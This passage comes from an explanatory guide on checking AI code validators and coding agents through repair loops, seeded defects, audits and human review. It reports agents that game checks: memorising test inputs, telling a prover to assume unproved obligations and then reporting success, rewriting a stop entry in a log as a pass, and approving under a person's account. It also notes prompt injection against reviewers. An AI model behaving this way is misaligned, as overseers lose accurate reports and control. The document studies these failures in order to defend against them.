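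The chosen attempts resolved 78.2% of the issues. The three models averaged 76.1%, and at least one of them succeeded on 84.4%, the most that any method of choosing could achieve. The verifier achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. It resolved seven more issues out of 500 than Opus alone (76.8%), but required two more attempts per issue and the comparisons. Zou and colleagues also tried the method with three attempts by MiniMax-M2.7, which judged its own work. The resolution rate rose only from 75.47% to 75.85%, at 3.5 times the cost. Scoring each attempt repeatedly reduces random errors but, as Kwok and colleagues point out, leaves the verifier's bias unchanged.

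Choosing among attempts can't damage a correct one, because it doesn't edit the code. But it can't help with the 15.6% of issues on which all three attempts failed, whereas a repair might. A repair loop can get some of both benefits by keeping each earlier version as a candidate and replacing the original only if a repair does better on the same checks.

### Stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. This limits the cost, but reaching the limit doesn't show that the code is ready. In an experiment by the security company Contrast Security, AI reviewers agreed on a problem but disagreed about how to fix it. When the loop reached its three-round limit, the main security issue was still there and the reviewers were reporting more findings than at the start. A harness should treat a change that reaches the limit as unresolved, not approved.

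*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. An agent repairs its code until it has dealt with the reviewer's comments or made five attempts. Revisions don't trigger another review, since that could continue forever. This is reasonable when Lean checks the proofs anyway, but in ordinary software it would leave the latest edits unreviewed.

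At the opposite extreme, the loop in *Adversarial Review* (2026) ends only if a reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and a critic immediately agrees. If the reviewer and critic each wrongly object to 15% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, 28% of sound changes will go back for another edit (1 − 0.85²). Requiring two consecutive passes with no findings has the same effect.

With a severity threshold, only serious findings go back to the coding agent. In Imbue's colour example, the fixer would not have received the request for tests, and the working code would have been kept. However, the threshold relies on the validator's severity labels, so a serious defect labelled as minor would not be sent back. The lesser findings should still go to the human reviewer.

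A team can also send back only reproducible findings, those that come with a test or an input on which the code fails. If this cut the false rejection rate from 15% to 3%, the chance of at least one false rejection in five rounds would drop from 56% to 14%. The agent also gets a clear target, as it did with the COBOL program. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) goes further and gives the agent one failing case at a time. The agent gets the next case only after the code passes the current one and selected earlier ones, and after a person or capable model has reviewed the results. But some real problems are hard to reproduce, such as a fault that depends on the timing of two requests, or a poor design, so a person should see those findings even if the agent doesn't.

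Handing the change to a human makes sense when the loop reaches its limit, the same finding keeps returning, or the reviewers' suggested fixes are incompatible. For most changes, a sensible default is to send back only reproducible findings, allow two rounds of repair, keep the best version that passed its checks, and pass everything that remains to a person. The two-round limit rests mainly on the small gain that Zhang and colleagues found after the second round, and a change as large as Abenhaïm's would need more rounds.

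### Satisfying the validator without being correct

A coding agent can fix the example in a finding without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose the validator reports that the /safedir function opens /safedir_old/passwords.txt. The agent could add a line that refuses any path beginning with "/safedir_old". The reported case no longer fails, so the validator may approve the change, but the function will still open files in /safedir2.

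Even without such a shortcut, a loop can increase the share of defects that the validator misses, because repairing rejected changes mainly removes the ones it detects. In the earlier example with 150 obvious defects and 50 subtle ones, subtle defects made up a quarter of the total before review but about four-fifths of those in approved changes.

Training strengthens this effect. Developers who train a coding agent to win a validator's approval reward any code the validator accepts, including wrong code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. According to *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), coding agents rewarded for passing tests have learned to write special cases for the tested inputs. *Knowing When to Stop*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z,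 gives an extreme example from SpecBench, a benchmark with visible and hidden tests. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs.

This can happen without training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) cites research in which feedback loops alone led models to exploit a faulty measure of success. A coding agent that receives a validator's objections round after round has the information it needs to do the same. The validator's false approval rate may therefore be higher on code that has been through many rounds than on the first drafts used to measure it.

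One defence is to keep a final check outside the loop, such as hidden tests or a different validator, and send its results to a person instead of the coding agent. If the agent receives the results and tries again, the check becomes part of the loop and the team needs a new one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* proposes a stronger check, a mathematical proof that the new program behaves like the old one. An agent can't pass it by memorising test inputs, but such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, which most pull requests don't have.

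## Checking the validator

A check outside the repair loop can be wrong too. If a team asks a third model to check the validator's verdicts, the team has to find out how often the third model is wrong, and using a fourth model to do that raises the same problem. Even when all the models agree, they may be making the same mistake.

At some point the team has to rely on something other than a model's opinion, such as results anyone can reproduce, known defects, or careful human review of a random sample. These can also fail, but the team can estimate how often.

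### Evidence that anyone can rerun

If the validator rejects the /safedir function and attaches a test that opens a file in /safedir_old, a developer can check the finding without trusting the validator. The developer can run the test and read its few lines to confirm that the function should have refused to open the file.

Approvals are harder to support with rerunnable evidence, because passing tests can't show that a change has no defects. Such evidence is therefore better at exposing false rejections than false approvals.

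*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a process for gathering such evidence. Before anyone writes code, a person approves a Verification Contract, which lists what the team must demonstrate before release. If users may read only their own documents, one entry might state that no request returns another user's document, whether directly, through search or in an export. The contract also names the evidence required, such as tests of many random sequences of requests.

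A verifying agent then writes tests from the specification without seeing the code. Once those tests are frozen, it reads the code and adds more. It also makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and checks that the tests detect them. When a test fails, the coding agent gets the failing input, the observed behaviour and the broken guarantee, but not the test itself. The final report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and a person decides whether to release.

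Sion and April tested only part of this process, the separation between the agent that builds and the agent that verifies. They used three small Python services, for documents and payments, room booking and equipment loans, with 46 seeded faults in all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Fresh sessions of the same model, and of GPT-5.5, then wrote tests independently:

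| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | Tests that wrongly fail correct code |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Fresh session, from the specification alone | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Fresh session, from the specification and code together | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Fresh session, specification first and code later | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code later | 85.1% | 2.3% |

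The builder's tests and the fresh session's tests (fourth row) did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. Of the other 12, the fresh session did better on 11. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the result rests on 12 faults, and there was no difference on the equipment loans service. GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Claude session, but this may reflect that one model's ability, so it doesn't show that using a second provider is useless.

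The faults that separated them involved behavior the builder had coded correctly but hadn't tested. For example, the payment service uses a key to stop a retried payment from going through twice, and the key must belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder got this right, but in ten opportunities its tests never caught the two seeded faults that tied a key or a page marker to the login session. The fresh session caught them six times. A coding agent's tests can therefore pass correct code and still fail to protect it from a later change.

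All 15 programs that the builder produced were correct, so the study could show how often independent tests block correct programs, but not whether they stop defective ones. With the tests from the fourth row, a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked 8 of the 15. Only 0.7% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. In a suite of 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is wrong.

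The original count was worse, at 14 of 15, because of a mistake in the program that ran the tests. Many of the verifiers' tests were parametrized, meaning that one test function runs several times with different inputs. Sion and April's harness called these functions without any inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the harness recorded each crash as a failed test. Of 323 tests that had seemed invalid, 282 had only this problem. The builder exposed the mistake by rejecting the complaints and pointing out that the tests had run without their inputs. Ordinary code can end the regress only if it works, so a harness should not count a test that it can't execute.

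### When a prover decides

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test suite can. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The agents also wrote contracts that state what each part of the code must do. A tool called GNATprove turned the code and contracts into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet its contracts. It then used automatic solvers to prove them. The project proved 49,280 obligations across about 78,000 lines of code.

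The agents couldn't make a false statement pass the prover's checks, but they could skip the checks. In an early version of one module, an agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it inserted a command that tells GNATprove to assume they are true, then reported success. A person noticed, and the team banned this use of the command. The agent later excluded code from proof in many places. The team couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them. A count of successful proofs is therefore incomplete without a list of everything assumed or excluded, and a person should approve each addition to that list.

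Defects also got through when the proofs were valid. An encoding routine for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM used two bits for each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In the SSH module, which sets up encrypted connections, the agent swapped two fields when deriving the keys. The initial exchange still worked, and the fault appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted packet to OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

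The proofs in both modules covered only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. They didn't cover whether the encoding or the keys were right, although Philipp calls the FrodoKEM case a correct proof of a wrong specification. The project proved full correctness for only a few components, including common hash functions and the AES cipher. Even there, the guarantee depends on the compiler, which the project didn't verify, and doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

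Proof may at least be starting to require less human time. The FrodoKEM work took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to do something similar by hand. This is a single comparison, from an employee of a security company, and the agent's specification still needed human review.

### Wrong and empty specifications

Suppose an agent proves that the /safedir function meets the specification "Every file the function opens is inside /safedir." A function that refuses every path also meets it, because it never opens a file. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes several automatic gates against specifications that are too weak. Hickey has not yet measured how well they work, but the example shows what each could catch.

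One gate rejects any proof that relies on unproved assumptions, which would have stopped the agent in Philipp's project from using them to suppress the prover's errors. Another requires a witness, an actual input that the specification covers and for which the result is right. This catches a vacuous specification, such as one that applies only to paths that are both absolute and relative, since no such path exists. It doesn't catch the function that refuses everything, because refusing any real path satisfies the specification.

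A mutation gate could catch a requirement missing from the specification. It puts bugs into a working version of the function and checks that the proof fails each time. If one mutant refuses every path and the proof still succeeds, the specification must be missing the requirement to open valid files. Hickey wants the proof to fail for every mutant, but this is too strict because some mutants behave exactly like the original, and somebody has to set those aside.

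Finally, a separate critic agent reads the original request and writes example inputs with the results they should produce, which the specification must imply. The example "/safedir/report.txt opens" would expose the weak specification.

A wrong specification is harder to catch than an empty one. For example, a specification might allow the function to open any path that begins with "/safedir". The faulty function from the start meets this specification, a witness is easy to find, and the proof fails for many mutants. Only the critic's examples could reveal the mistake, and only if they include a directory such as /safedir_old. The regress therefore returns, because the specification itself needs checking, but a person now has to check one sentence instead of the whole change.

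Reading the specification before the code helps find such problems. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The fresh session that worked from the specification alone asked about this in three of five runs. The builder never asked, and neither did the session that received the specification and code together. Questions like this should go to whoever requested the change, because an agent that answers them itself may build its guess into both the code and the tests.

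### Seeded defects

To estimate how many defects a validator misses, a team can give it changes with known defects and count how many it rejects for the right reason. If it catches 48 of 60, its measured recall is 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%, so the validator might miss anywhere from one in eight such defects to almost a third. With 240 defects and the same recall, the interval would narrow to about 74–85%.

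If a team needs a recall of at least 80%, the lower end of the interval should be at least 80%. On 60 defects, the validator would have to catch 55 to meet that requirement. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an audit of a related problem in gates that accept an answer when a model's confidence is above a threshold. When the developers chose that threshold from the measured accuracy alone, with no margin for error, the gate fell short of its target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

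The best seeded defects resemble the mistakes that the team's own coding agents make. Past bugs are a good source, and the team can restore them by undoing the fixes in a copy of the current code. The set should include both wrong lines and omissions, such as a missing permission check. Each defect should also pass the team's deterministic checks, because a defect that fails them would never reach the validator in practice. Sion and April enforced this automatically by requiring every fault to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden suite. For each defective change, the team should add a sound one of similar size, so that a validator can't score well by rejecting everything.

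Testing a validator on past bugs can make it look worse than it is. If the validator reviewed the code at the time, the bugs that reached users are the ones it missed. Bugs from before the team adopted the validator don't have this bias.

Planted bugs tend to make a validator look better than it is. They are often single, local edits that stand out from the surrounding code, whereas a natural mistake may come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole change. In RTLReviewBench, models approved natural mistakes about three times as often as artificial ones. Sion and April's results are consistent with this. The builder's tests caught 95% of the mechanical mutants in the median service, but only 77% of the faults that the researchers had designed for the documents service. Recall on planted bugs is therefore more useful for detecting a change in the validator than for predicting how many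 real defects it will miss.

The team needs to hide seeded defects carefully when the validator can explore the repository. If the team restores an old bug, the fix is still in the version history, the issue tracker and perhaps the validator's own notes, so the test should run on a copy without any of these. The description and branch name should look like those of any other change, and neither the coding agent nor the validator should be able to read the list of seeded defects. If the team mixes seeded defects with live work, a fixed rule must prevent them from being merged.

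A set of defects also becomes less useful as people use it. Suppose the validator misses the directory-name hole, and somebody adds "check for directories with similar names" to its instructions. If it catches the hole next month, the team has learned only that the new instruction works. The team should therefore keep one set for improving the validator and another only for scoring it. If anyone adjusts the validator because of a defect in the scoring set, the team should move that defect to the other set and replace it with a more recent bug.

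Seeded defects can also be used to check tests. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present *Zero2Repo*, a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories and hidden tests determine whether they succeeded. Before releasing a task, the researchers check that a correct implementation passes its tests and that versions with injected defects fail.

### Auditing a random sample of approvals

Seeded defects test only the kinds of fault the team has thought of. To find others, people can review a random sample of approved changes as thoroughly as if no validator had seen them.

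Suppose they audit 300 approvals and find no defects. If 1% of all approvals were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If an audit of 300 approved changes finds no defects, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its approved changes are defective. When an audit finds no defects, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes audited. If the auditors instead find one defect in the 300 changes, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

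This assumes that the auditors would notice any defect. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 audits puts the limit at about 2%. In the CriticGPT study, experienced contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did, so a team shouldn't take its auditors' ability for granted. It can plant some defects in the audit to measure how many the auditors catch. It should also hide the validator's comments and mix in some rejected changes, so that the auditors don't know the verdict. Auditing the rejected changes also gives an estimate of false rejections.

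The 1% limit applies to the share of approved changes that are defective, not to the validator's false approval rate, which is the share of defective changes that it approves. If 10 of a coding agent's 1,000 changes are defective, a program that approves everything will have a false approval rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its approvals are defective. The audit measures the risk in the code the team accepts, and seeded defects help show whether the validator reduces that risk.

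Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that auditing only the cases where the validator and another check disagree misses every defect that both overlooked, so the sample must also include ordinary changes that nothing flagged. Jarmak also shows why random audits can't replace testing with seeded defects. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

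A team may want to audit risky changes more heavily, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose that 120 of the invented team's 720 approvals concern security. Auditors examine all 120 and find six defects, then examine 180 of the other 600 and find three. Those 600 probably contain about ten defects (600 × 3/180), so about 16 of the 720 approvals are defective, or 2.2%. Dividing the nine defects found by the 300 changes audited would give 3%, which is too high because security changes are overrepresented in the sample.

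### Tying a verdict to an exact version

An approval is evidence only about the code that the validator examined. Jarmak recommends recording the version of the change, the version of the validator and the environment in which it ran. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, makes the version of the change easy to record, because every saved version has an identifier computed from its contents. The merge rule should require the identifier in the verdict to match that of the code about to be merged, not just require an approval somewhere on the pull request.

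The record should also identify the version of the shared code that the change will be merged into. Suppose the validator approves the /safedir function because its caller resolves symbolic links first. If another pull request removes that step before the function merges, the function will no longer be safe, even though its own code hasn't changed.

Findings can also stay open after the code they describe has changed. According to Anthropic's documentation for its code reviewer, a later run closes a finding after the developer fixes the problem, but only if the pull request is set up for a new review after every push.

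Some runs should produce no verdict. The model may time out, a tool may crash, or the system may have cut off part of the change to make it fit. When OpenCodeReview skips a very large file, its approval likewise covers only the rest of the change. Counting such runs as approvals lets unexamined code through, while counting them as rejections sends the coding agent to fix a fault that nobody has found. The system should instead record "no verdict", block the merge and run the review again.

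Zero2Repo shows how common incomplete runs can be. Of 306 attempts to build a repository, 172 (56%) were unsuccessful, but 51 of those never received a complete test result. All 172 score zero, which is reasonable for a benchmark that requires a finished product. Yang and colleagues record the reasons separately, so a reader can see that 47% of the fully tested attempts failed. Their system also requires at least one test to have run before it counts a pass, because otherwise any code would pass an empty test suite.

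Missing instructions can have the same result as missing tests. Jarmak's own review system won't pass a change if it can't find its configuration, because without rules it would accept anything. It also reads its rules from the shared code, never from the proposed change, so an author can't weaken them in the pull request under review.

### When the check alters the evidence

A validator with permission to edit files can change the code it is judging. The Daily AI Pulse's *An AI code reviewer can change the evidence* (2026) describes a report filed on 25 October by a contributor to Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. The contributor had run four reviews of fixed versions of pull requests. In three of them, a reviewing model edited a source file to test its behaviour and then restored it, so Git correctly reported no differences from the original afterwards.

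Editing code to see whether a test result changes is a good way to investigate a suspected bug, but other reviewing agents were working in the same folder at the time. Suppose one agent temporarily corrects the faulty path comparison in the /safedir function. Another agent that reads the file at that moment will find nothing wrong and may approve code that the pull request doesn't contain. Comparing the files before and after the review wouldn't reveal this.

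The report doesn't show that any agent read a temporary edit or that a wrong approval followed, and four runs are too few to establish how often such edits happen. But the design made them possible. An earlier version of Qwen Code's review instructions, titled *Code Review*, gave the reviewer tools for editing files and directed it to read, test and edit in a single working copy. By the day after the report, according to The Daily AI Pulse, agents were instructed to make edits in a disposable copy, but an instruction can't guarantee that they will. The surrounding software can separate edits from the source more reliably by giving each agent its own copy for experiments and supplying the source directly from the saved version, which doesn't change when the working folder does.

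### When an agent keeps the records

Abdo and Brom studied what happens when an agent runs and records the checks on its own work. Their workflow uses Claude Code to carry out long projects in small blocks of tasks. After each block, a coordinating agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory. If it finds a change that no task had declared, it is supposed to record the change and stop.

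The coordinator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks across nine pieces of work, five of which produced books or research documents instead of software. The check stopped the work in only four cases. Most of the changes were harmless, such as temporary files from a cloud storage program, but the coordinator had no authority to decide that. It also recorded other undeclared changes as declared, so 11 is an undercount.

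In one case, the coordinator recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script changed the wrong line, so the original entry remained. If the script had worked, the log alone would not have shown that the rule was broken.

The workflow's reviewer was also less independent than its design intended. Of 81 prompts to the reviewer, 39 included text from the coordinator, such as claims that it had fixed earlier problems. For one project, which accounts for 29 of the study's 111 reviews, all the evidence about the reviewer came from a record that the coordinator kept. Abdo and Brom acknowledge that this record is the agent's own account and that they can't check it against a transcript.

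They designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code also did much of the analysis, so these counts may not apply elsewhere. But a single attempt to rewrite a log is enough to show that an agent shouldn't have write access to the log used to check its work. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks, save the results, enforce the stops and compose the reviewer's prompt, though they haven't tested this. Sion and April similarly recommend that the coding agent's harness should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier.

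The record must also show who gave an approval. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve every change. In 71 of the 263 merges under that rule, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Giving each agent its own account, without permission to approve as a person, would prevent this.

### Retesting after a change

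Every measurement of a validator applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools. Jarmak recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, the kind of code, the scoring rules or the answer format changes. Rewording the instructions, even just to clarify them, can change how readily a validator rejects code.

A team that uses a vendor's validator may not know when the vendor changes it. Anthropic, for example, tunes its reviewer using counts of developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the reviewer's comments. The team should therefore test the validator at regular intervals as well as after making its own changes.

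The old and new versions should review the same set of defects, so that the team can compare results defect by defect. Suppose the old version caught 48 of 60 and the new one catches 45. The new version may have lost three defects and gained none, or lost ten and gained seven. Either result could easily be chance. Six losses and no gains would be harder to attribute to chance, because two equally good versions would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. The team should still look at the individual losses, because three missed permission checks are more worrying than three unrelated misses. Because verdicts vary between runs, each version should review every defect several times, which also lets the team measure the flip rate. The team should decide in advance what result would rule out the new version, as VeeReview's developers did before their tool failed its accuracy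 test.

Audits take longer to redo when the validator changes. A team that audits 25 approvals a week needs twelve weeks to reach 300, enough to limit the share of defective approvals to about 1% if it finds no defects. If the validator changes after four weeks, the team has only 100 audits of the old version, and finding no defects in those gives a limit of about 3%. A team that switches models every month will never reach the 1% limit at this pace. It can keep the same model for longer, if the provider allows it, or audit more approvals each week.

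### A schedule

For a team with several hundred changes a month, these checks could fit together as follows:

| When | What to check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At every verdict | Compare the recorded versions with the code about to merge. Rerun any failing test that supports a rejection, in a clean copy. Confirm that the review covered the whole change. | Record no verdict and repeat the review |
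| Every week | Audit 25 random approvals and a few rejections, without showing the auditors the validator's comments. | Find out why the validator was wrong, and add the case to the tuning set |
| Every month | Run the hidden set of seeded defects and sound changes. | Have people review the affected kinds of change in full |
| Before changing the model, instructions, tools or harness | Run the old and new versions several times on the same set. | Keep the old version |
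| Every quarter | Combine the audits of each version. Replace seeded defects that people have used for tuning. Test the auditors with seeded defects. Break the gate on purpose. | Correct the process before relying on its figures |

The team can break the gate on purpose by removing its configuration, forcing a timeout or submitting a change that is too large for the validator. None of these should result in an approval. The team should also run tests with known correct results in every format the validator uses. One parametrized test of this kind would have exposed the fault in Sion and April's harness before the study began.

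A smaller team can audit less and accept a looser limit. If it audits 60 approvals and finds no defects, the limit is about 5%. The team should still keep the checks in the first row, because ordinary code can do them with very little effort, and without them the team can't be sure which code its other measurements apply to.

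## What is left for the human reviewer

Seeded defects and audits measure a validator directly, but they take effort. Most published figures from live use instead measure how developers responded to the validator's comments, because that data is easier to collect.

### What deployment figures measure

Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to comments are positive. Neither figure measures precision, because an author may make a needless edit to avoid a longer argument, or dismiss a real problem. Authors also often use Codex to make the edit, so the same model may both write a comment and accept it. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was right. A quick thumbs-down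 would have recorded each of those comments as a false alarm. The figures don't measure recall either, because developers can't react to a comment the reviewer never made.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. The increase doesn't show whether the comments are right or how many defects the reviewer misses. Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. A finding that nobody marks counts as correct, so this figure doesn't establish a precision of 99%. If 20% of findings were false alarms and engineers marked only one in twenty of those, the reported rate would still be 1%.

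GitHub says that Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews and posts nothing in the other 29%. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a reviewer that commented on a random 71% of pull requests would produce the same ones. The 29% without comments includes both sound changes and changes whose defects Copilot missed, in unknown proportions.

*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) reports that the mean time to merge a pull request in one of OpenHands's repositories fell by 58% after the company, which develops coding agents, introduced a review bot. Merging gets faster if the bot helps authors fix problems early, but also if people read less carefully. The paper also reports precision and recall, but defines them unusually. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that authors adopted, and a pull request with no suggestions counts as perfect. Recall is the share of all adopted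 suggestions that came from the bot, so it can rise even when the bot finds nothing new. If authors adopt six suggestions from the bot and four from people, the bot's recall is 60%. If people get busy and contribute only one of the adopted suggestions, it rises to 86%.

Automated review doesn't guarantee faster merging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

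### Reviewing with the AI's comments in view

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. By the time of her talk, she was already seeing people rely on the AI reviewer for verification. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of the developers asked said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers had found ways to deal with most other problems of AI review, but not this one.

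Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect in an experiment with 29 developers. They planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs. Developers reviewed programs unaided, with a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), or with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers told them that an AI had written this last review.

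| | Unaided | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who started from them added few more. Unaided developers found half of all the planted issues. If the aided developers had found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. They may have fallen short partly because the remaining issues were harder than average, but they also concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had flagged. They kept 89% of its findings, and the extra issues it contributed were mostly minor.

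The differences in time could be due to chance, but the AI comments showed no sign of saving time. Even developers with the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code.

With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The developers were also reviewing unfamiliar programs with an older model. A current validator would probably find more of the serious issues, but that wouldn't necessarily make a person look beyond its list. Suppose someone who finds half of all defects unaided reads the 40 defective changes that the invented team's validator approved. That person would catch 20 of them, but only 8 if the validator's approval made them less careful and they found just one in five. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code first and use the AI's review as a further check. This won't save time, so it makes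 most sense for changes where a missed defect could do serious harm.

### More changes for each reviewer

Many reviewers now have less time for such careful reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

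The kind of review that pull requests received also changed:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

People wrote more reviews than before, but far too few to keep up with the extra code. If the shares and the volume are measured from the same starting point, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

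Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors weren't significantly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the pressure on reviewers may be lower elsewhere.

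Of 239 respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source repositories for AI research and development, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

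In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. The shift is partly a benefit of leaving small errors to AI and partly a response to having too much to read. Nearly half (49%) said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this had become less common. One developer used to read less rigorously when a colleague had a good record, but now reviews every pull request as if an intern had written it. A good record is a less reliable guide when the reviewer can't tell how closely the author read the agent's code.

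### How much should a person read?

Newman and colleagues note that OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and Debian, which develops a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request. The main argument for human review is that a person must be responsible for the code and that validators still miss too much. Yang and colleagues tested reviewers on CRBugBench, a benchmark of past pull requests and the bugs that developers later found in them. On 1,000 open-source pull requests, the top five comments from the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Reading code also keeps people familiar with the system. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he was reluctant to fully automate code review because it was his main way of understanding what was happening in the product.

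This policy requires an approval, but it can't ensure that the reviewer pays attention. If the number of changes doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, people may comply by approving code they have barely read. Human review also misses bugs. The CRBugBench bugs that surfaced only after merging had all got past whatever review took place at the time, and the AI reviewer found 64.2% of them.

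Having people read only risky changes takes less of their time. OpenHands' review bot rates each pull request as low, medium or high risk and sends the high-risk ones to a person. People can then spend an hour on a change to access control instead of a minute on each of sixty routine edits. But this policy depends on judging the risk before a person has read the change. Anthropic describes a one-line edit that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a service. Its AI reviewer caught the problem, but a validator that missed it would probably also have rated the edit as low risk. People who read only risky changes may also gradually lose the knowledge of the surrounding code that they need to judge those changes.

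The company StrongDM goes further and forbids human review of the code its agents write. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection. It proposes requiring several agents, perhaps running on different models, to agree before a change is approved. It acknowledges that instructions hidden in a change can manipulate a reviewing agent, and that author and reviewer may share blind spots, which requiring agreement does little to guard against.

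Others want people to read something shorter than the code. Hickey proposes that a person read a formal specification of perhaps 25 lines, while a proof checker confirms that thousands of lines of code satisfy it. He estimates this would cut the reading by more than 90%, but hasn't yet measured the saving. He has measured some of the cost on five software components written in Rust, where having an agent specify and verify its own code always cost more, up to 2.9 times as much.

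In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou describes a less formal arrangement. He no longer reads changes line by line. Several agents look for faults in each change, while he settles disputes and checks whether the change fits what the company knows but has never written down, such as that a customer may have left because of an earlier version of the same feature. Danjou admits that his agents share blind spots, and relies on deterministic checks that he wrote and read himself. A defect that all the agents miss doesn't cause a dispute for him to settle. Unwritten knowledge is also a reason not to rely on specifications alone, since a proof can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

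For most teams, reading by risk is the most workable of these policies, as long as the validator doesn't decide the risk alone and people audit some of the unread changes.

### Deciding which changes need a person

Reading an approved change is worthwhile if:

P(defective) × P(reader finds the defect) × cost of failure > cost of reading

In the invented team, 5.6% of approved changes are defective. If reading a change takes 30 minutes and the reader finds half of the defects, reading saves time overall when a failure would create more than 30 ÷ (0.056 × 0.5) minutes of work, or about 18 hours. Most mistakes on a help page would create far less. A flaw in access control might easily create 200 hours of work, and then reading saves time if more than one approved change in 200 is defective.

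Nobody knows these probabilities for a single change, but a team can approximate the calculation with three questions:

1. **What happens if the change is wrong?** Ordinary code should set the level from the files and functions the change touches, using a list that people maintain. Access control, payments, personal data, database structure and deployment belong at the high level, as do the validator's own rules. The validator may raise the level but never lower it.
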